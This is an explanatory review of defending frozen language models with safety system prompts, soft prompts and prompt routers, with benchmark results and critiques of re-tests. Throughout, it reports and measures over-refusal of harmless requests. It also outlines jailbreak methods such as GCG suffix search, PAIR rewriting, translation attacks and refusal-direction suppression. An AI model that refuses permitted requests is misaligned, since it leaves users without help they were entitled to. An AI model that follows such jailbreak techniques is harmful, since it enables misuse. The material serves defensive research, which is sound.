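# Safeguarding a frozen language model with a generated system prompt

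## System prompts, frozen weights and the measures of safety

A large language model generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Each prediction depends on the input text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most work on making these models safe changes the weights. Since 2024, several research groups have instead left the weights unchanged, or "frozen", and tailored a safety instruction to each request before the model answers it. That instruction usually goes in the system prompt, the text that a deployer places before the user's message to govern the model's behaviour.

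The deployer is typically a company that has built a tutoring service or a help desk on somebody else's model and found that the model answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. The obvious fix is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* page, the customised model produces the wanted style and content more reliably. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) credits these "rank decomposition matrices" with reducing the compute and memory that fine-tuning needs.

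Both routes can be unavailable. A deployer who reaches the model through an API, an interface that receives and returns text over a network, has no weights to train, and the provider's training service may be discontinued. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that organisations which had never run fine-tuning on its platform could no longer start. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, active existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, although the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. A deployer who has the weights may lack the hardware to train them, or may want to use one unmodified copy for many products.

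A guard classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, usually so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe ones. A widely used example is Llama Guard, which *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a safeguard model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B.

### How a system prompt changes the output

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a row in a large table inside the model. That row, a list of a few thousand numbers, is the token's embedding. Each layer of the model takes the list at every position in the text and computes a new one. These intermediate lists are called hidden states. In a step called attention, the model computes the new hidden state at each position partly from a weighted sum over the positions before it. After the last layer,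 the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

The system prompt enters at the beginning of this process, as tokens like any others. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), whose *Sysformer* recomputes the system prompt for each request, write the model's output as M(*p*) for the user's prompt *p* alone and M(*s* ⊕ *p*) with a system prompt *s*, where ⊕ means "joined end to end". The function M is the same in both expressions, but every later position draws on the earlier ones, so changing *s* changes the hidden states for the user's words, the final hidden state, and the odds on the first token of the answer. Those odds matter a good deal because once the model has produced "I cannot", those words are part of the input for everything that follows.

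Providers also train and instruct their models to give weight to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command", which resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users according to their level of authority. Anthropic puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and revises it periodically. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, those revisions do not apply to developers using the API.

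A system prompt can have a large effect on a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with and without a "guardrail" system prompt, and read every response by hand. The prompt raised full refusals of unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5%, but it also raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions with Meta's cautious default system prompt and 14% without it. Meta later dropped the prompt, partly in response to this finding. Röttger and colleagues also found the effect of a system prompt crude. The guardrailed Mistral model declined to justify discrimination against some groups but readily justified it against others.

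### Soft prompts

A written prompt can only use embeddings from the model's table, which has one row per token. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors that occupy the same place in the input as word embeddings but need not match any word. The term in this sense goes back to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* by Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), who wanted an alternative to handwritten prompts. If the user's text has *n* tokens and each embedding has *e* numbers, the embedded text is an *n* × *e* matrix. Lester and colleagues put a trained *p* × *e* matrix in front of it and passed the resulting (*p* + *n*) × *e* matrix through the model as usual.

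Training the soft prompt takes labelled examples. For each one, the procedure measures how probable the model makes the correct output, then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each number in the soft prompt to make that output more probable. The gradient passes through all the frozen weights, but only the prompt's numbers change. For the largest model Lester and colleagues used, with 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt had 20,480 trained numbers, or 4,096 per token. On this model, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, but they performed worse than fine-tuning on smaller models.

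Soft prompts are easier to optimize than "hard" ones. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) explains that finding the best hard prompt means searching over discrete words, whereas a soft prompt can be adjusted in small steps in a continuous space. However, Lester and colleagues could not interpret their trained soft prompts, apart from traces of the words they had used as starting points, so a deployer cannot audit a safety instruction in this form by reading it.

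### Prompt modules and the access they need

Lester and colleagues used one fixed soft prompt per task, identical for every input. A safety prompt is whatever part of the input is there to make the model behave safely. It can be fixed in the same way, whether it consists of words or vectors. An adaptive prompt depends on the request, so a component outside the frozen model, called the prompt module, has to produce it.

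The simplest prompt module chooses. It keeps a stock of ready-made prompts, sorts the incoming request and attaches the prompt that fits; a module of this type is a router. Another sort of module writes a new instruction or warning for the request at hand, generally by calling a language model. Both end in ordinary text, so both work through an API, and the deployer needs no more access than any paying customer has. A module that computes vectors needs more. It has to hand the frozen model a matrix where the API expects a string, which means running the model on one's own machines, or at least reaching past the embedding table. (Some designs insert their vectors deeper, among the hidden states, and then need access to that layer as well.)

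Running such a module may require access only to the embedding layer, but training it usually requires gradients through the whole frozen model. Computing these gradients takes a great deal of memory. Sharma and colleagues stopped at models of 8 billion parameters because they could not fit the backward pass for anything larger. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, sorts attackers by the same kind of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, gray-box access adds limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes weights and gradients. By the same scheme, defenders need only black-box access to use written prompts but mostly need white-box access to train vectors. Defenders who train vectors this way keep the model frozen by choice, since anyone who can compute gradients through a model could in principle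 also fine-tune it.

An adaptive prompt might help a model answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest pairs harmless questions with harmful near-copies, and one pair is about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) and killing a person. Suppose the deployer's fixed prompt tells the model to refuse anything that could help someone kill or injure. The model refuses the question about killing a person. It receives the same prompt with the Python question and has to work out unaided that the rule does not apply. It may fail because the word "kill" now appears in both the rule and the question. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to "lexical overfitting", a learned shortcut from alarming words to refusal. They suspect that these words appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training, but could not check because the training data are not public.

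With an adaptive prompt, the module processes the question first. For the Python question it might supply "This is a programming question; answer it fully", and for the violent question "This request seeks help with violence; decline and offer support". A vector-computing module would do the equivalent with two different matrices. Both designs move part of the judgement, and the opportunity for error, from the frozen model to the module. If someone phrases the violent question in programming terms and the module misclassifies it, the frozen model receives a harmful request with an instruction to answer fully, which is worse than what the fixed prompt would have given it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk in their design, where the user's words directly influence the system prompt.

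### Jailbreaks, refusals and the refusal gap

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Chao and colleagues formally define the attacker's task as finding, for a harmful goal G, any sequence of tokens P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where JUDGE is a procedure for deciding whether the response fulfils the goal. This definition is slightly broader than the usual meaning of "jailbreak" because it includes plain requests that a poorly protected model fulfils.

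The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model refuses. Researchers compute it separately for harmful requests, where a high rate is good, and for harmless requests, where a refusal is called an over-refusal. The refusal gap, which Sharma and colleagues use as their main measure, is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. It is zero for a model that refuses either everything or nothing.

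In an invented example, a deployer tests 120 harmful and 80 harmless requests. Under a strict fixed prompt, the model refuses 108 of the harmful requests (90%) and 20 of the harmless ones (25%), a refusal gap of 65 percentage points. Under an adaptive prompt, it refuses 105 of the harmful requests (87.5%) and 4 of the harmless ones (5%), which widens the gap to 82.5 points. The adaptive prompt scores much better on this measure, but it lets three more harmful requests through, and a deployer in a sensitive field might well prefer the strict prompt. Because the gap gives equal weight to a point of over-refusal and a point of missed harm, it helps to report the two rates beside it.

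The same subtraction on XSTest's full-refusal rates shows that the guardrail prompt widened Mistral's gap from 22.7 points to 77.9. Llama 2's default system prompt narrowed its gap from 83.5 points to 61.5. The model already refused nearly every unsafe question without the prompt, so the added caution mostly made it refuse more harmless ones.

These figures also depend on whether human readers or software count the refusals. Röttger and colleagues also ran a simple string match for phrases such as "I cannot" over the same responses. For the guardrailed Mistral model, this method found refusals on 67% of unsafe questions and 15.2% of safe ones, a gap of 51.8 points, compared with 77.9 points from the human readers' counts.

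Attack success rates are even less reliable. A response can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker, so the success rate is not simply the inverse of the refusal rate. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore score each response as (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2, where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. Compared with human raters, string matching for non-refusal overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language-model evaluator following Souly and colleagues' criteria counted 2.7%. Of the 50 final responses they examined,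 31 had only translated the request back into English.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. A harmful request usually counts as a success if any one of up to K responses passes the judge. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. In the main benchmark, none succeeded under any evaluator. With 100 responses per request, half succeeded according to the language-model evaluator, though nobody had checked that evaluator's accuracy against human labels and some of the outputs were incoherent. A low success rate can also be misleading. Hong and colleagues found that some models answered a harmful request when asked plainly but gave no harmful answer to a disguised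 version, in some cases because they could not understand the disguised version.

### The recurring test sets

Four collections of prompts supply most of the numbers in this literature.

- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and 100 harmless ones matched to them by topic, so that "outline a business model for a fake charity" has a counterpart about businesses that misused donations.
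- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, all of them specific enough for a grader to check the answer, and no harmless half; to compute a refusal gap on it, Sharma and colleagues borrowed the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench.
- AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts that a language model wrote, and Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe contrasts, each a single English sentence, and it exists mainly to catch over-refusal.

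## Fixed safety prompts and how they act on the model

A fixed safety prompt adds less overhead than almost any other defence, since the model only has to process some extra tokens. An adaptive prompt also needs a prompt module, so it has to work noticeably better than a fixed prompt to be worth using. The best-known fixed prompts date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on models that have long since been replaced, but they are still the usual comparison for adaptive methods.

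Xie and colleagues proposed the self-reminder for ChatGPT in 2023. It is a handwritten text reminding the model to answer responsibly, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the model. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it against five jailbreak attacks in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*. On Llama-2-7B, which had extensive safety training, it cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 1.4%. On Vicuna-7B, which had much less, the average stayed at 70.8%. The Vicuna figures with and without the reminder match to the percentage point under all five attacks, which is odd because even a useless prompt would normally change a few answers.

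In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found similar variation with three other written prompts on eight chat models of 7 billion parameters. They used Llama 2's official safety prompt, a version with only its first two sentences, and Mistral's official prompt. For each request they sampled 20 answers and counted the model as complying if any was harmful. Without a safety prompt, Mistral-Instruct v0.1 complied with 65% of harmful requests. The full Llama 2 prompt reduced this to 20%, Mistral's own prompt to 31%, and the short prompt only to 55%. Llama 2 chat complied with no harmful requests even without a safety prompt, and adding its official prompt raised the share of harmless requests it refused at least once from 4% to 21%.

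This counting rule is strict. With the full Llama 2 prompt, only 47 of Mistral's 2,000 answers to harmful requests were harmful (about 2.4%), but a fifth of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

### What a safety prompt does to the hidden states

Zheng and colleagues considered two possible explanations for why a safety prompt has this effect. Models might not recognise harmful requests well, in which case the prompt helps them to. Or they might recognise harmful requests well enough but often fail to refuse them, in which case the prompt makes refusal more likely.

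To tell these apart, the researchers needed harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise similar. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 questions of each kind, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

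For each question, the researchers recorded the model's final hidden state, which determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Each state consists of thousands of numbers, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most, and plotted the questions along the top two.

Even without a safety prompt, a straight line could largely separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. All three prompts shifted the questions in similar directions, usually partly towards the region where the model refuses more, whether the questions were harmful or harmless. The prompts apparently made the models more likely to refuse in general, which fits the extra refusals of harmless requests in Llama 2 and in the guardrailed Mistral model that Röttger and colleagues tested.

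Zheng and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a probability, to predict how likely the model is to refuse a question from the question's position in the reduced space. They fitted it to the share of refusals among the 20 answers to each question. The "refusal direction" is the direction in which the predicted probability of refusal rises fastest.

Other researchers estimate such a direction by contrasting the hidden states of refused and accepted inputs, then change the hidden states directly, without a prompt. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), earlier work showed that suppressing the direction removes refusals and enables jailbreaks. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), a direction trained with gradients controlled refusal with fewer side effects than the usual estimate.

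The plots show two directions, which account for about 55% of the variation in Llama 2 chat's hidden states but only 23% in CodeLlama's and 26% in Mistral-Instruct v0.1's. The next four directions showed no added separation. A more serious limitation, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that all their questions were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a prompt could help a model recognise harm in more ambiguous requests.

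### Training a prompt to move requests in opposite directions

If a written safety prompt pushes all requests towards refusal, a better prompt would push only the harmful ones that way. Zheng and colleagues trained such a prompt with Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusts them as a soft prompt while the model stays frozen.

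Let *x* be the last hidden state for a request with the original prompt and *x*′ the hidden state with the trained one. DRO first reduces a hidden state to its position along the top four principal directions, g(*x*) = Vᵀ(*x* − *a*), where V holds the four directions and *a* is the centre of the data. The logistic regression then gives a refusal score R(*x*) = *w*ᵀg(*x*) + *b*, where *w* is the refusal direction. Training looks at the change in this score, D = R(*x*′) − R(*x*), and computes

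refusal loss = −*l* · log σ(D) − (1 − *l*) · log(1 − σ(D))

where *l* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and σ(D) = 1/(1 + e^(−D)) squeezes D into the range from 0 to 1. At the start D is zero and the loss is 0.69 for either kind of request. If the prompt raises the refusal score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful request and climbs to 2.13 for a harmless one. Minimising it therefore moves the two kinds of request in opposite directions.

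A second loss has the same form but uses a regression fitted to harmfulness instead of refusal, so that the model keeps the two kinds of request apart. These two losses only see four directions out of thousands, and training could wreck the rest of the hidden state without affecting them. DRO therefore adds a penalty on drift in all the other directions, ‖Uᵀ(*x*′ − *x*)‖²/*n*, where U holds those directions and *n* is the length of the hidden state. The full objective is

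total loss = refusal loss + harmfulness loss + 0.001 × drift penalty

DRO uses the labels *l* only during training. Once deployed, it attaches the same vectors to every request, harmful or not. These vectors can still move the representations of harmful and harmless requests in opposite directions, because attention combines the prompt with the request and the frozen model's hidden states already distinguish the two. A well-trained fixed prompt can therefore treat harmful and harmless requests differently, so an adaptive method has to show more than this.

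Training took 160 steps on the 200 synthetic questions. The results below are averages over the eight models, with training started from the full Llama 2 prompt. AlpacaEval measures general quality as the share of harmless instructions on which a language-model judge prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

| Measure | No prompt | Written prompt | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance on 100 AdvBench requests | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
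| Compliance on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 65.9% | 62.5% | 63.5% |

On 100 new harmless questions, DRO also cut refusals from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%. Removing the refusal loss raised compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 1.6% to 7.8%, so most of DRO's effect came from training along the refusal direction. This result is stronger evidence than the plots that the direction matters. Removing the drift penalty lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 52.6%.

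Zheng and colleagues also looked up the vocabulary words nearest to the trained vectors. Under one measure of distance, these words matched the original prompt exactly in 18 of 24 cases and differed only slightly in the other six. Anyone auditing the soft prompt this way would read Llama 2's official text and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

### Training a prompt against an attacker

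DRO's training questions contain no jailbreaks, but two other methods from 2024 train the defence against attacks. Both use the search procedure from an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make an agreeing answer, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", more probable. A defender can run the same search to make a refusal more probable. Finding the defender's string requires gradients, but the string consists of real tokens, so the defender can send it through an API.

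Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, frame the problem as a contest. The attacker's loss, −log p(harmful answer | input), is low when the harmful answer is probable. The defender's loss, −log p(refusal | input), is low when a refusal is probable. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) looks for the suffix that minimises

defender's loss on *x*\*, where *x*\* is the jailbroken version of the request with the lowest attacker's loss

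This is a minimax objective because the defender minimises the damage from the attacker's best move. (The formula contains two minimisations only because each side's loss is low when that side succeeds.)

Nobody can search all possible jailbreaks, so Zhou and colleagues used three kinds: GCG, a handwritten template from the website Jailbreak Chat, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Training ran for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B with 25 instructions from AdvBench. Every 50 steps, the procedure picked the jailbreak with the lowest attacker's loss against the current suffix. At each step, it used gradients to list 256 promising replacements for each of the suffix's 20 tokens, tried 64 random replacements from these lists and kept the best.

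The suffix transferred to models it had not been trained on. On JailbreakBench, it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. It was much less effective against the handwritten template on Vicuna, where the success rate fell only from 79% to 70%. HarmBench, another test collection, was a harder test because four of its six attacks were not used in training. Average success there fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues warn that the protection may weaken against attackers stronger than those in training, and the HarmBench results partly support this.

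All of RPO's training requests were harmful, and nothing in its objective penalises a suffix for making the model refuse harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues reported that this caused no unnecessary refusals, and suggested that the suffix merely strengthens the model's existing tendency to reject harmful requests. But Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts also push harmless requests towards refusal, which gives some reason to doubt this.

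Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), from Mo and colleagues, does include harmless requests. It trains a 15-token prefix and a 20-token attack string together. Each round first updates the attack string to make a harmful answer more probable, then updates the prefix to minimise

α × loss on helpful answers to harmless requests + (1 − α) × loss on refusals of attacked harmful requests

where each loss is again the negative log probability of the wanted answer and α sets how much the harmless requests count. The harmless requests came from a collection of questions that people had typed into Bing. Most such questions look nothing like a harmful request, so they probably teach the prefix little about XSTest's question on killing a Python process.

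Mo and colleagues reported that PAT cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B, with almost no loss of general ability. The training simulated only GCG, but the prefix also worked against other attacks, including PAIR. However, the 25 harmful training prompts and the test requests both came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

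### What competing researchers found when they re-ran the methods

Two papers from 2026 test these prompts again as baselines for new methods. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares PAT, RPO and DRO on five models with its own method, which computes a vector inside the model for each request. The tests used nine types of harmful prompt, from plain requests to GCG and PAIR attacks, and 500 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, such as one from someone who "bombed" a test and wants help with an apology. In each cell below, the first number is the average attack success rate and the second is the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered.

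| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.77% / 94.45% | 5.70% / 75.80% | 2.56% / 70.60% | 1.64% / 92.40% |
| Deepseek 7B | 59.52% / 91.45% | 62.13% / 86.80% | 57.97% / 97.60% | 40.05% / 95.40% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.39% / 90.91% | 21.26% / 79.00% | 2.95% / 11.80% | 16.23% / 85.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.63% / 69.36% | 8.74% / 68.40% | 3.53% / 70.00% | 6.09% / 76.20% |
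| Openchat 3.5 | 71.20% / 96.45% | 69.28% / 96.20% | 71.40% / 89.20% | 62.85% / 98.00% |

On Vicuna, RPO stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model also stopped answering most of the difficult harmless prompts. If every failed attack counts as a refusal and every unanswered harmless prompt as an over-refusal, the refusal gap shrank from about 56 points to about 9. Judged only by attack success rate, RPO would have looked like an excellent defence here. On Openchat, RPO made almost no difference to attack success. On Deepseek, PAT did slightly worse than no defence.

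Small differences in this table mean little. Obidov and colleagues describe using 230 prompts per attack and 500 harmless prompts. The defended models' scores are consistent with those counts, but many of the undefended scores are not. For example, no whole number of successes out of 230 gives the 3.12% reported for one attack on undefended Llama 3, and no whole number out of 500 gives 94.45%. The undefended models probably answered a different set of prompts. This hardly matters for RPO's collapse on Vicuna, but we can conclude only "no visible benefit" from comparing 71.40% with 71.20% on Openchat.

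In *HiRoute*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared RPO and DRO with a router that mixes soft prompts by type of risk. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and a safety rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that give no material help. On Mistral-7B, the safety rate rose from 53.2% without a defence to 91.5% with RPO and 90.7% with DRO, but over-refusal also rose, from 1.2% to 40.5% with RPO and 18.0% with DRO. The pattern was similar on Zephyr-7B. On Vicuna-7B, over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 23.3% with RPO and 14.5% with DRO. GPT-5.4 judged the safety of the responses, and the researchers checked only 20 by hand.

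Neither group is neutral, since each wanted to show that its own method was better. They chose the models and test sets, and they had good reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Prompt training is sensitive to settings such as the number of steps and the starting text, so even someone acting in good faith can easily end up with a weak version of an unfamiliar method. Obidov and colleagues give no training settings for PAT, RPO or DRO, so readers cannot tell whether, for instance, they trained a new RPO suffix for each model or reused one. The inventors' own tests may favor their methods for the same reasons, and all five papers present their own method as the best overall.

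At least one of Obidov and colleagues' re-test results is hard to reconcile with the original. Zheng and colleagues tested the same Openchat model and found that the written Llama 2 prompt alone cut compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 78% to 1%. DRO, which starts from that prompt, also scored 1%. In Obidov and colleagues' test, 24.35% of plain harmful requests still succeeded under DRO. Their requests came from AdvBench and two other benchmarks and may have been harder, and the two groups judged answers differently, but a poorly trained copy of DRO would also explain the gap. Findings on RPO's effect on general knowledge also conflict. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Zhou and colleagues found that the suffix lowered Vicuna-13B's score only from 0.50 to 0.49. Obidov and colleagues found a fall from 54.70% to 26.00%, about what guessing would give.

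The evidence that RPO causes over-refusal is stronger. Two competing groups found it on different models with different harmless prompts, and the way RPO is trained plausibly explains it. The size of the effect is much less certain. Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B with RPO still answered roughly three quarters of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 11.8% for Vicuna-13B on a different test set.

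The re-tests of DRO conflict. Chen and colleagues found substantial over-refusal on all three of their models, but Obidov and colleagues found that Llama 2 answered more of the difficult harmless prompts with DRO than without it. Zheng and colleagues measured their own low over-refusal figure on harmless questions that they had generated in the same way as the training questions, so it is weak evidence of how DRO affects unfamiliar ones.

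Chen and colleagues report that both RPO and DRO, which compete with their own method, raise Mistral's safety rate by nearly 40 points. This claim deserves more trust than those favouring their own method because it goes against their bias, and it makes fixed prompts hard to dismiss as ineffective.

Neither 2026 comparison includes an ordinary written safety prompt, the baseline most deployers would try first, so neither shows how much a new method that beats RPO and DRO improves on one. Zheng and colleagues had shown that a written prompt can be a strong baseline. When they applied GCG attack strings optimised on Llama 2 to all eight models, the written Llama 2 prompt alone cut average compliance from 54.1% to 13.3%, and DRO lowered it to 3.1%. These strings were not optimised against the prompt itself, and an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

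## Choosing a written instruction for each request

A router picks one of several ready-made prompts for each request. If the prompts are written in words, an auditor can read every instruction the model might receive. The hard part is learning which prompt suits which request.

*Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes CCLUB (Consensus Clustering LinUCB Bandit), a router that learns from experience which of 90 system prompts to use for each request. Several language models wrote the prompts, following ten strategies. One strategy is to have the frozen model check the request against a list of forbidden categories. Another is to have it imagine a benevolent context, such as a novel, and answer within that context if it is plausible. Many jailbreaks use the same tactic, so a harmful request that the router sends to this kind of prompt might be more likely to succeed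 than it would with no system prompt.

### Weighing helpfulness against safety

After each answer, one scoring model rates its utility and another rates its safety, both from 0 to 1. The deployer sets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and CCLUB looks for the prompt with the highest expected value of

*w* × utility + (1 − *w*) × safety

Suppose prompt A has a utility of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5, and prompt B has 0.6 and 0.9. At *w* = 0.8, A scores higher, with 0.82 against 0.66 for B. At *w* = 0.2, B scores higher, with 0.84 against 0.58 for A. The choice switches at about *w* = 0.57. Because CCLUB estimates utility and safety separately, a deployer can change *w* for each request without retraining the router, for example lowering it for a children's mode.

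A weighted sum lets helpfulness make up for harm, which some deployers will not want. Zhang and colleagues also consider a safety floor, where the router picks the most useful prompt whose expected safety reaches some minimum. They argue that, under standard conditions, setting a floor is equivalent to setting a suitable weight. Those conditions can fail when the pool of prompts is finite. For example, if the pool also contains a prompt C with a utility of 0.7 and a safety of 0.72, a floor of 0.7 rules out A and selects C, which is more useful than B. But no value of *w* would select C, because A or B always has a higher weighted score. A deployer who needs a floor should therefore program it directly instead of choosing a weight.

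### How CCLUB learns from its choices

CCLUB receives a score only for the prompt it used, not for the other 89. This makes choosing a prompt a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to keep trying different machines to learn which pays best, and loses money on the bad ones.

The router uses a numerical description of each request. A standard sentence encoder produces a list of numbers that mostly reflects topic and wording, so "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb" can get similar lists, although a prompt that works well for one could be disastrous for the other. CCLUB adds a second list, taken from the hidden states of a small guard classifier, that reflects how risky the request looks. On XSTest, the combined list separated safe questions from unsafe ones better than the sentence encoder alone.

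K-means, a standard clustering procedure, then sorts the requests into 50 clusters, and each new request joins the cluster with the nearest centre. The router doesn't distinguish between requests in the same cluster, so at any given moment and weight, they would all get the same prompt. If the questions about killing a Python process and killing a person land in the same cluster, the frozen model again has to tell them apart unaided.

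In one of the main experiments, 5,000 requests spread over 50 clusters left an average of 100 per cluster, barely enough to try each prompt once. CCLUB copes with this by describing each prompt with 256 numbers, half of them related to helpfulness and half to safety, so that a score for one prompt also says something about similar prompts. For each cluster, it fits two linear formulas,

predicted utility = *x* · θᵤ and predicted safety = *x* · θₛ

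where *x* holds the prompt's 256 numbers and the two θs hold weights learned from past scores.

CCLUB also shares data between clusters. It keeps one network of links for utility and another for safety. At the start, every cluster is linked to every other in both. When the learned utility weights of two clusters differ by more than their combined margins of error, CCLUB cuts their utility link. It does the same for safety, and it pools data only along links that remain in both networks. For example, a prompt that asks for detailed answers might score high on utility in both a cluster of chemistry homework and a cluster about making drugs, but its safety scores would differ. Once CCLUB cuts the safety link between them, good results on homework no longer count directly in favour of using that prompt for drug questions.

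This "hard safety gate", as Zhang and colleagues call it, does not always stop risky and harmless clusters from sharing data. All clusters start out linked, and CCLUB separates the risky ones from the harmless ones only after it has collected enough scores. Data can also travel along chains of links. If the homework and drug clusters are both still linked to a third cluster, they go on sharing data even after CCLUB has cut the link between them.

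To choose a prompt, CCLUB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, then combines the utility and safety figures using *w* to get an upper confidence bound. A prompt with an estimated score of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.20 would beat one with an estimate of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05. Trying the uncertain prompt shrinks its bonus, so the router stops using it if it turns out to be bad. This is a sensible way to learn, but it rates a prompt of unknown safety as safer than its estimate.

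CCLUB picks prompts at random in the opening rounds, without using its estimates. Zhang and colleagues themselves call random exploration unacceptable in high-stakes deployments because it may cause severe safety violations. They propose training the router on past requests before it goes live (a warm start), but the algorithm as written still includes the random rounds.

### The regret bound

The regret on a request is the expected score of the best prompt in the pool minus that of the prompt the router chose. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected total regret over T requests grows no faster than

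*d* / (*p* γ² λ) × log T + *d* × √(MT) × log T

up to a constant factor. Here *d* is the number of features per prompt, *p* is the probability of the rarest cluster, and M is the number of groups into which the clusters really fall. γ measures how far apart those groups are, and λ measures how well the prompts cover every direction of the feature space. The first term is the cost of finding out which clusters belong together, and the second is the cost of learning which prompts suit each group. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per request shrinks towards zero.

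The proof assumes that the pool never changes, that scores are linear in the prompts' features, and that requests arrive independently with fixed probabilities. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's motivation, which is that jailbreaks and safety norms keep changing. An attacker whose request succeeds will send more like it.

The bound also requires λ to be above zero, but 90 prompts can cover at most 90 of the 256 directions in the feature space, so in the experiments λ is zero and the first term is infinite. Restating the bound in the directions the prompts cover might fix this, but with 90 features, a single group and 5,000 requests, the second term would still be about 54,000 before any constant factor. Actual regret cannot exceed 5,000, because each request adds at most 1. The theorem therefore describes the very long run and cannot explain how CCLUB performed in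 the experiments.

Low regret does not guarantee safety either. If none of the 90 prompts stops the frozen model from answering a harmful request, a router with zero regret still delivers a harmful answer.

### CCLUB's results

The frozen model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues sampled 6,000 requests from two collections of safe and unsafe questions and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. A reward model scored utility, and an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier scored safety. The router's risk features come from a smaller classifier in the same family, so the router may have learned some of the larger classifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not report refusal rates or attack success rates, so readers cannot calculate a refusal gap.

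CCLUB earned 5.04% more cumulative reward than the strongest baseline, which learned separately for each cluster without pooling, and 10.98% more than the best baseline without clusters. Some of the baselines without clusters learn one policy for all requests, and these tend to settle on something close to a single fixed prompt. The second comparison is therefore indirect evidence that routing can beat a well-chosen fixed prompt, at least as scored by these models.

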